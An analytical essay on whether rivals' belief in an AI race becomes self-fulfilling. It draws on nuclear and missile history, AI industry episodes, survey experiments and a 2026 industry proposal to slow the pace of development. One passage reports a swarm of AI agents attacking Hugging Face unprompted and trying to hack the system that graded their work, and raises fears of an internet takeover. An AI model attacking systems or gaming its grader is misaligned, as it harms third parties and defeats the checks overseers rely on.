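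How much a speech should matter depends on how much more likely a rival is to give it if that rival intends to race. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70 percent chance that America would go slowly if China did. An American official then gives a speech that is one and a half times as likely if America intends to race as if it doesn't. Beijing's estimate falls to 61 percent, below the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game, so China races. If Beijing had started at 95 percent, the same speech would have lowered its estimate only to 93 percent, and China would still have gone slowly. If it had started at 30 percent, China would already have been racing before the speech.

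American politicians give speeches about beating China whether or not they have any plan to do it, so one and a half is probably too high for most of these speeches, though it may be too low for a few. Beijing has more reason to listen when House Speaker Johnson rules out a moratorium, because he can keep a bill from reaching the floor. It also has more reason to listen when the head of a frontier developer promises to go faster, because that person can order the chips needed.

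## Tracing whether a belief in a race made a rival speed up

A speech or an order for chips could push a rival into racing, but only the historical record can show whether a particular one did. Suppose side A says that side B is racing, and B later speeds up. To find out whether A's belief had anything to do with it, an investigator has to answer five questions:

1. What did A believe about B, and when?
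2. What was B doing at that time?
3. What did B learn of A's words or acts?
4. What did B do next?
5. What would B probably have done anyway?

If B was already racing, A's belief was accurate from the start, though A may still have made B go faster. If B never learned what A said or did, A can't have provoked B. The last question, what B would have done anyway, is the hardest, and people who blame race talk for a race tend to skip it. If B's spending on chips grew by 20 percent a year before A spoke and by 25 percent a year afterwards, A's statement might explain the extra 5 percentage points but probably not the rest.

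Large programmes also take so long that their dates can mislead. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the US Navy will have spent 25 years developing and building its planned Columbia-class submarines when the last one enters service in the 2040s. A rival that launches a submarine a year after an American speech must have ordered the submarine long before the speech. The investigator should therefore look for the date of B's decision.

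The effects of race claims need to be traced separately from the effects of policies. A claim that China is racing can affect what China does only by changing what people there believe. A ban on selling chips to China deprives Chinese companies of those chips and gives them a reason to make their own, whether or not anyone there believes in an AI race. If a belief in a race led to the ban, that belief can still be self-fulfilling through the ban's effects, but toning down speeches would do little to prevent this. If the ban had an unrelated reason, China's reaction to it is not evidence about race claims.

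Evidence that A influenced B is strong if records of B's decision, or a good comparison with B's earlier behavior, link the change to A. It is suggestive if the timing or some testimony fits but B might well have done the same anyway. It is absent if nothing links B's conduct to A.

### The race against a German bomb

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) examines two American weapons programmes that grew out of fear of a rival. On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to urge work on an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus, and the two physicists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP in its most expensive year.

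Hitler decided against a similar effort in June 1942. Albert Speer, who ran armaments production, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Materials and labour were scarce, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the project, couldn't rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. Belfield relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for this history, and on the historian Adam Tooze for Germany's shortages.

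The American scientists were wrong about Germany, but their belief was not self-fulfilling in that case, because Germany never began a crash programme to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project was secret, so German leaders had little to react to.

The Soviet Union did speed up, though the scientists hadn't named it as their rival. In Belfield's account, it had no serious nuclear programme during the war, but it tested a bomb on August 29, 1949. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), a shorter version of the argument, says the Soviets could not have built their bomb so quickly without stealing secrets from the American project. The evidence that the American project sped up the Soviet one is therefore strong, but public talk of a race played no part in the speed-up.

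How much the project sped up the bomb's arrival is much less certain. Belfield thinks it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because such spending would have been harder to justify after the war. He wonders whether international control would have had a better chance if the bomb had come after Stalin's death in March 1953. But a Soviet government that knew a bomb was possible had its own reasons to want one, and nobody can say how long it would have waited to build it.

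### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. In November, outside advisers told President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the United States faced a "missile gap". Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later recalled that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands during the 1960s. With that many, the Soviets could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

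It was the second such alarm in a few years:

| Feared gap | What American officials expected | What the Soviet Union had | What the United States built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers, 1954 to 1957 | Hundreds of long-range bombers | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, which could not reach the continental United States | A fleet of more than 2,500 bombers |
| Missiles, 1957 to 1962 | Several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 | Four ICBMs in 1961, in Ellsberg's account | About 40 ICBMs by 1961 |

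The figure of four comes from Ellsberg's 2017 memoir, which describes a secret intelligence estimate. A memoir written more than half a century later isn't the best source for an exact number, but even if the Soviets had five times as many, they had far fewer than several hundred.

Ellsberg concluded that Soviet leaders had deliberately passed up a crash missile programme in the only years when it could have given them a first-strike capability. Khrushchev had encouraged the opposite belief by saying that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". His boasts are one of the better examples of words speeding up a rival, though in this case the words were Soviet and the rival was the United States. They were convincing partly because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik.

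On October 21, 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric let the Soviets know in a speech that Washington no longer believed in the missile gap. Belfield, following Ellsberg, describes two Soviet nuclear tests as the immediate response. One of them, on October 30, was the Tsar Bomba, the largest explosion ever set off, at more than 50 megatons. The speech can't have caused that test, because Khrushchev had publicly announced it on October 17 and such a bomb can't be designed and built in nine days.

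Belfield suggests more cautiously that Gilpatric's speech may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and the speech may have persuaded Soviet leaders that Kennedy would rather humiliate them than bargain. That is possible, but the Soviet Union's nuclear disadvantage is at least as good an explanation. According to The New York Review of Books, former defense secretary William Perry put the count at about 5,000 American warheads to 300 Soviet ones, and a gap that large gave Soviet leaders reason to put missiles in Cuba whatever Gilpatric had said.

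The Soviet Union began to build up its ICBM force about five years after the American sprint. This looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the Americans feared a large Soviet missile force, built their own and then faced the force they had feared. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the missiles of 1961 were liquid-fuelled and unprotected, and Soviet planners may have been waiting for better ones.

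Belfield adds a case in which Moscow made the mistake. President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviets assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they violated it and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Their belief never became true, because the United States did not restart its programme. A reader of Belfield's essay mentions another case, in which Japan supposedly began a biological weapons programme before the Second World War because Westerners were writing that such weapons should be banned. If this is true, even a call for restraint can be taken as evidence of a race.

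### Were they wrong to prepare?

Hindsight makes the people who prepared look more foolish than they were. In 1939 Germany's brutal government had some of the world's best nuclear physicists and was about to invade Poland. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have been 20 times as bad as building an American bomb needlessly, and an American project could have prevented that monopoly. The project was worth starting if the chance of a German bomb was above 5 percent, and few people at the time could have confidently put it lower. A reader made this objection to Belfield, who accepts that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. The Bulletin article says they were "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942.

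The same calculation gives a different answer once the chance of a German bomb is close to zero. In the fall of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to resign for this reason, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling the others why. Another reader points out that the other scientists had access to much the same information. The Americans didn't slow their missile programme after the new estimate of 1961 either. By then many people's careers and budgets depended on these programmes, so the work could continue even after a good reason for starting it no longer applied.

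These cases also don't show how often governments exaggerate a rival's progress. Belfield chose them as warnings, and he mentions an error in the other direction. American officials expected the Soviets to need ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets built one in four. When a reader complained that such cases did not affect the essay's conclusions, Belfield replied that he hadn't tried to establish which error was more common. The missile gap therefore doesn't prove that today's warnings about China are false.

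AI may be especially open to this kind of mistake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI relatively easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has. An impressive demonstration could mislead rivals in the same way as Khrushchev's boast about turning out missiles like sausages.

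### Google, OpenAI and ChatGPT

The five questions produce uneven answers for AI:

| Episode and rival | Did words speed up the rival? | Did acts speed up the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding, 2015 (Google) | Absent | Absent for the first years |
| China's AI plan, 2017 (China) | Absent | Suggestive |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 (Google) | Absent | Strong, for the launch of a chatbot |
| Chip controls, 2022 (China) | Absent | Suggestive, for chipmaking only |
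| AI Action Plan, 2025 (China) | Absent for speed, suggestive for harm to safety advocates | Absent |

Altman's 2015 email to Musk shows that OpenAI's founders feared Google. Their fear was reasonable, since Google had bought DeepMind, a laboratory that openly aimed at AGI, the year before. Google knew about OpenAI before it was announced that December, and made large counteroffers to researchers OpenAI was recruiting, including Ilya Sutskever. But Google made those offers to keep its staff, and nothing in the emails or in its public conduct shows that its research sped up over the next few years because OpenAI existed.

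Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but had still not opened it to the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google's managers then reportedly declared a "code red", and less than ten weeks after the release the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. Google already had the technology and had been holding it back, so it seems very unlikely that it would have announced a chatbot that winter without ChatGPT.

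Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology a day after Google announced Bard. This announcement is weaker evidence of a reaction, because Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019 and had good reason to use its models anyway.

Google was responding to a popular product that threatened its search business. It didn't need to believe anything about AGI to do that, and it would probably have reacted the same way to a chatbot from a company that had never mentioned a race. The episode shows that Google released a product earlier, but not whether it also trained larger models sooner than it otherwise would have, which matters more for safety.

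A longer chain of events fits the idea of a self-fulfilling belief rather well. Fear of Google helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ChatGPT made Google hurry. But OpenAI's founders were right that Google was pursuing powerful AI, so at most they sped up an existing race. If OpenAI had never existed, another company might also have released a popular chatbot by then.

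### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan of 2017

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game that originated in China. The Obama administration published a national plan for AI research that October. AlphaGo then beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and two months later China's State Council published its AI plan.

The order of events suggests that Beijing was reacting to developments abroad, but China would very likely have promoted AI in some form anyway. China-US Focus places both the 2017 AI plan and "Made in China 2025" in a drive for technological self-reliance meant to counter American dominance, and the latter dates from 2015, before AlphaGo's match against Lee. East Asia Forum's *Embattled China seeks greater technological self-reliance* (2021) reports that China had made "indigenous innovation" a theme of its science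 policy in 2006, while still seeking close ties with the world economy. AlphaGo and the American plan may help to explain why AI got a plan of its own in 2017.

An American race claim is hard to blame for this, because American fears of losing an AI race to China came after the Chinese plan. The plan's influence on Washington is easier to trace. Transformer reports that the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt cited China's "plans, resources and progress" when it asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

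### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer attributes the restrictions partly to a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. China's efforts to make its own chips grew afterwards. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American controls and China's response.

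But China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on when it became more serious. The study counted terms that signal worry about foreign technology in almost half a million articles about science and technology from the newspapers of Chinese government bodies. One of the researchers summarises the results in *Why China is going it alone on technology*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter. Terms such as "network security" became much more common after late 2013, when Edward Snowden's revelations showed how deeply American intelligence had penetrated foreign systems. Terms such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance" rose sharply in 2018, when the Trump administration threatened to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from the American technology it needed. Official policy documents show similar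 shifts.

The researcher acknowledges that other causes could explain the timing, but finds Xi Jinping's rise to power an unconvincing explanation. We can't observe what China would have done if Washington had left ZTE and Huawei alone, and it might eventually have reached much the same policy. Still, in each case the language changed soon after a sudden American act, which is much better evidence than a general impression that relations were getting worse.

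The ZTE case also shows that the two sides can act for very different reasons. Washington was punishing a company for violating sanctions, which had nothing to do with AGI, but Chinese officials learned that the United States could destroy one of their largest technology companies by withholding parts. By 2020, according to China Leadership Monitor, Xi was calling domestic innovation and less dependence on foreign technology "vital to the survival and development of our nation". *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance* (Segal 2021), also published before the chip controls, described conflict with the United States as starting a long restructuring of China's economy.

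The question for 2022 is therefore how much the controls added. ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025) says the ZTE case raised the alarm and the controls of 2022 and 2023 "intensified" the push. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* describes Chinese chip policy as a "relentless steamroller", which suggests that American decisions matter less than the plan's own momentum. Both could be right, and a researcher could learn more by comparing Chinese spending on the technologies that Washington restricted in 2022 with spending on similar ones that it left alone. If spending on the restricted technologies rose much faster, the controls would be a likely cause.

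Even if the controls greatly increased China's effort, that would not show that they sped up Chinese AI, because a rival can try harder and still advance more slowly than it would have without controls, at least for some years. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues that Chinese companies now need more chips, more electricity and larger data centres to match American performance. The point is sound despite FDD's position. People who call the controls self-defeating usually mean that China is trying harder, while those who call them a success usually mean that it is advancing more slowly. Neither effect would show that Beijing has joined a race to superintelligence.

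### The AI Action Plan and its Chinese readers

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, during the week of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks of New America, who was in Shanghai, told Transformer that a Chinese participant in one of the meetings had complained that the plan made things very hard for people in China trying to advocate safety guardrails.

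This is the most direct testimony in any of these episodes about the effect of American statements, but it is one remark by an unnamed person, reported by someone who already doubted that rivalry was the right framing. The participant said an argument had become harder to win, but Transformer doesn't identify any safety rule that China then dropped or project that it sped up.

Chinese safety researchers kept working with Americans. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, published by China Focus, reports that researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026 to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. It says such exchanges have intensified even though the two governments are not coordinating on regulation. The participant in Shanghai may still have been right, because researchers can hold more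 meetings while losing influence over their own government.

Some of China's leniency toward its AI companies also came too early for the plan to explain it. The lighter rules for generative AI that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes took effect in August 2023. Earlier American race talk might have influenced them, but so might an ordinary wish to help a new industry.

Researchers can directly study what Chinese readers learn of American race claims. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyses 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mention it. Among those discussing Amodei's essay, 18 percent do.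 One financial outlet translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment company's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities".

The analysis attributes these omissions mostly to individual editors, who may have been censoring themselves or may have thought their readers cared more about technology. As a result, many Chinese readers received the forecast of superintelligence without the call to beat China to it. This is evidence against the simple account that American essays frighten the Chinese public into a race. However, the originals are freely accessible in China, so officials can read them, and a reader can decide from the forecast alone that China needs superintelligence.

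### Survey experiments on race wording

Experiments can show what would have happened anyway, because researchers choose at random who reads which message. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some respondents read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking.

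The message about staying ahead had little effect. The Musk version of the warning reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent, but the Hawking version had no clear effect, and neither warning clearly raised support for cooperation. Testing three messages on two outcomes gave six results, so the one notable result could be partly luck.

Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore couldn't test the effect of hearing about a race in the first place, only the effect of an extra message on people who had already heard about one. Respondents also didn't see investment and cooperation as opposites, since their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

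*AI on the Battlefield?* studied 2,500 Americans and found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Competition didn't change their support for global limits on such weapons. Fear of an enemy can't easily explain the effect of allies. Some respondents may have found the weapons more acceptable once other countries had them.

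The Chinese experiments come closer to measuring how people on the other side react. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025) reminded Chinese internet users either of competition with the United States in AI or of American sanctions on Chinese companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies, especially men and people with college degrees. The researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* (Larsen, 2021) preregistered the design, with 2,400 planned participants and about 250 to 300 in each group. Separate groups read about competition and about hostile American policies, as is necessary to compare the effects of words and acts. But both groups only read messages, so even the second message measured the effect of hearing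 about an act.

*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three experiments in China on American trade barriers. Learning about the barriers reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade, and parallel experiments found the same for technology cooperation. Some respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular. These results support the view that American actions can make cooperation less popular in China, but they don't show that the Chinese government responds to that change in opinion.

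Ordinary polls are less useful here, and their results depend heavily on wording. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, 33 percent of Americans wanted the fastest possible AI development after considering the threat of Chinese leadership. The group calls this "a 14% increase", which could mean a rise from 19 percent or from 29 percent. The poll also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that some people changed their answers because the second question hinted at what the pollster wanted.

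Other polls suggest that Americans can want to lead in AI without wanting to give up safety rules to get there. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of the 2,702 voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries including China and the United States, found strong support for regulation in all of them.

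None of these studies measures whether talk of a race in one country makes decision-makers in a rival country speed up. They surveyed members of the public, most of whom read messages about their own country's choices. A closer test would show some Chinese AI researchers or policy advisers an American official's race claim and others a neutral statement about the same technology, then ask them all which projects they would fund and whether they would support a joint limit. Advisers to the Chinese government might not answer a foreign researcher candidly, so a Chinese university would probably have to run the study.

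## Comparing claims with conduct when rivals offer to slow down

"We would slow down, but they won't" is partly a prediction that the speaker would slow down if the rival did. Nobody could check this for the American frontier developers while all of them were going fast. Then, on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day. Their companies' conduct since then is the best evidence so far of whether such claims are accurate.

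### What each reading predicts

| If this is true | A rival's offer to slow down should lead to |
|---|---|
| The developers are in an assurance game | Slowing by the others, on condition that the rival slows too |
| They are in a prisoner's dilemma | Agreement in words, little slowing by anyone alone, and support for a law that binds everyone |
| The race claim was an excuse | A new obstacle each time an old one disappears, and resistance to a binding law |
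| Belief in a race was driving the race | Lower expectations of the rival's speed, and then slower plans |

A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma and a company using the race as an excuse to go fast would both keep training at full speed, but they should react differently to a proposed law that slows everyone equally. The first should welcome the law as a way out, while the second should oppose it or find fault with every draft. The test isn't perfect, because a company can safely praise a law that it expects Congress to reject.

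A reply to an offer is also weak evidence of a company's intentions if one that secretly meant to race could give the same reply without hurting itself. Aggressive players have good reason to sound peaceful, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Letting outsiders watch training runs is therefore more informative than endorsing an essay, because it would hurt a company that meant to race.

### What Amodei offered

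In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

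By pacing he meant slowing down without halting. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
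2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This depended on the other companies, and some of it needed government support for legal reasons.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. This depended on Washington and Beijing.

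The only unilateral commitment in September was therefore to let people watch, which does not by itself slow development. It could still matter a great deal in an assurance game, where each developer needs a way to know that the others have slowed down.

Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent, though AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles.

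The plan also included a race claim. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) notes Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In November Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but he had written in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If both estimates are right, American companies can't safely slow down for that long unless China slows down too or tighter chip controls lengthen the lead.

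### The replies from OpenAI and SpaceXAI

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz reports no commitment from Musk, and notes that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Musk therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though he might also sell it less computing power if it slowed down.

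The agreement followed earlier signs of support for slowing down. In an essay on pacing AI's self-improvement, Fist and Khan describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asked the government to back international work on tools for controlling how fast AI development is automated. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter on social media, and on the same day Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

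In August, a month before Amodei's offer, OpenAI had also said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. This suggests that OpenAI can sometimes slow down without a promise from its rivals. It also makes the test harder to interpret, since any caution OpenAI showed in the autumn may have begun in August.

### A gift to China, or to Anthropic?

President Trump answered the essay by posting that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that a country can win either by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatens both. The plan requires developers to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once anyone can download it. China already leads in open-weight models, and its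 Qwen model had three billion downloads in six months.

Leavy has a good point about the race for adoption, and Congress should consider it before writing rules on open weights. But evaluators at Anthropic would hardly affect that race. The other half of the argument, about superintelligence, depends on American companies slowing down by more than their lead, which Amodei's condition rules out. The best reason to think they might anyway is that nobody can measure the lead precisely. If the companies think they are 12 months ahead but are only six months ahead, they could follow the plan and still fall behind.

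Other critics thought the plan would benefit Anthropic. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that it would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the same case at length. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for restraint, had reported two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes, and he argues that every proposal in Amodei's essay would help Anthropic.

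A leading developer gains if everyone agrees to keep their current positions, but it has the most to lose if it slows down alone. Karpf's objection is therefore strong against the joint limits and much weaker against anything Anthropic does by itself. Karpf also predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals "if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way", which outsiders can check.

Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is more practical. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, many will apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. He thinks the result could resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

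Bauschard objects to the China condition itself. He accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would be leading in, by how much, and for how long. He argues that a better model doesn't produce drones without minerals, factories and trained soldiers. He adds that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development.

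Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's fear that AI could escape its makers and his warnings about China, in which AI obeys the Chinese state. The passage Bauschard quotes partly answers this, because in it Amodei says Chinese projects would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". But an attack by an American company's agents prompted Amodei's essay, which makes the contrast with China hard to accept.

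### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. If the leading AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, a court might treat them as a cartel agreeing to sell a worse product. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety.

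Within a week, both remarks appeared in a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers allege Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI, and that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it creates a problem for anyone hoping for an assurance game, because developers in such a game need to tell each other "I will if you will", and a plaintiff can present those words as evidence of an illegal agreement.

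Some critics doubt that the obstacle is real. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The law still leaves companies ways to slow down. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement with anyone, so antitrust law can be an excuse for not signing a pact but not for doing nothing. Congress could also set the limits itself, and companies could obey them without negotiating with each other. In November Amodei took up both alternatives. If he had wanted the waiver only as an excuse, we'd expect him to have avoided them and kept demanding the waiver.

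### What the companies did by December

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. By early December, the main commitments stood as follows:

| Commitment | Who would act | What it waits on | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Nothing | METR's staff at work |
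| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Nothing, after Anthropic went first | Agreements with four organisations |
| Delay of at least six weeks in training the next model | Anthropic | Nothing | Under way until January |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | Anthropic | Nothing | Adopted as an "experiment" |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | All frontier developers | A law | Proposed |
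| Common limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies | Rivals, antitrust law and governments | No agreement |
| Limits on self-improving AI worldwide | The United States, China and others | Governments and a means of verification | No agreement |

Access for independent evaluators is the clearest case of one company matching another. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have had employee-like access since October. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

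So Altman kept his promise, though in a somewhat weaker form. Neither arrangement has the legal force that Karpf thinks necessary. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

METR has at least published an estimate that is in tension with Amodei's appeal. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was a large part of the reason. This doesn't prove that METR is independent, because investors might be as pleased by faster improvement as a regulator would be worried.

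The delay is the most substantial act of restraint by any of the companies. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training a model, from November to January. ABC News reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Judging the importance of that transfer would require knowing how many people still work on capabilities.

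Smaller research projects continue during the delay. Amodei admits in a footnote that they will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

Elsewhere, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and in November Alibaba released Qwen4-Max and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. These releases are weak evidence that nobody slowed down, because companies usually make the important decisions about a model months before launching it. Decisions made after September 12 are better evidence, such as when to start the next large training run and how much computing power to give it. Anthropic has disclosed one such decision.

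### How much time the restraint buys

A six-week delay in training would delay the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days, according to the median estimate in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress built at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Researchers keep finding better methods while they wait, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November.

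Anthropic's 14-day wait does more in this model. It targets recursive self-improvement directly by keeping each new frontier model out of AI research for two weeks. If Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland's median estimate is that it would put off the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four:

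| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These forecasts are medians from very wide ranges, and the second row assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Nobody has yet measured a slowdown, and the closest thing to a measurement shows rapid progress instead. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported on November 20 that the length of the software tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. But most of the data must reflect work done before September, so it can't show whether anyone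 slowed down afterwards.

METR's estimate for Anthropic illustrates the scale. If Anthropic progressed at twice last year's rate but stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress over the full year as it did last year. Amodei was right when he warned that progress would "still seem fast".

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a car near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog, slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models will bring AI to the point where nobody can stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days, and only if no progress happened during them. His main objection is that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't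 adopt it alone. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

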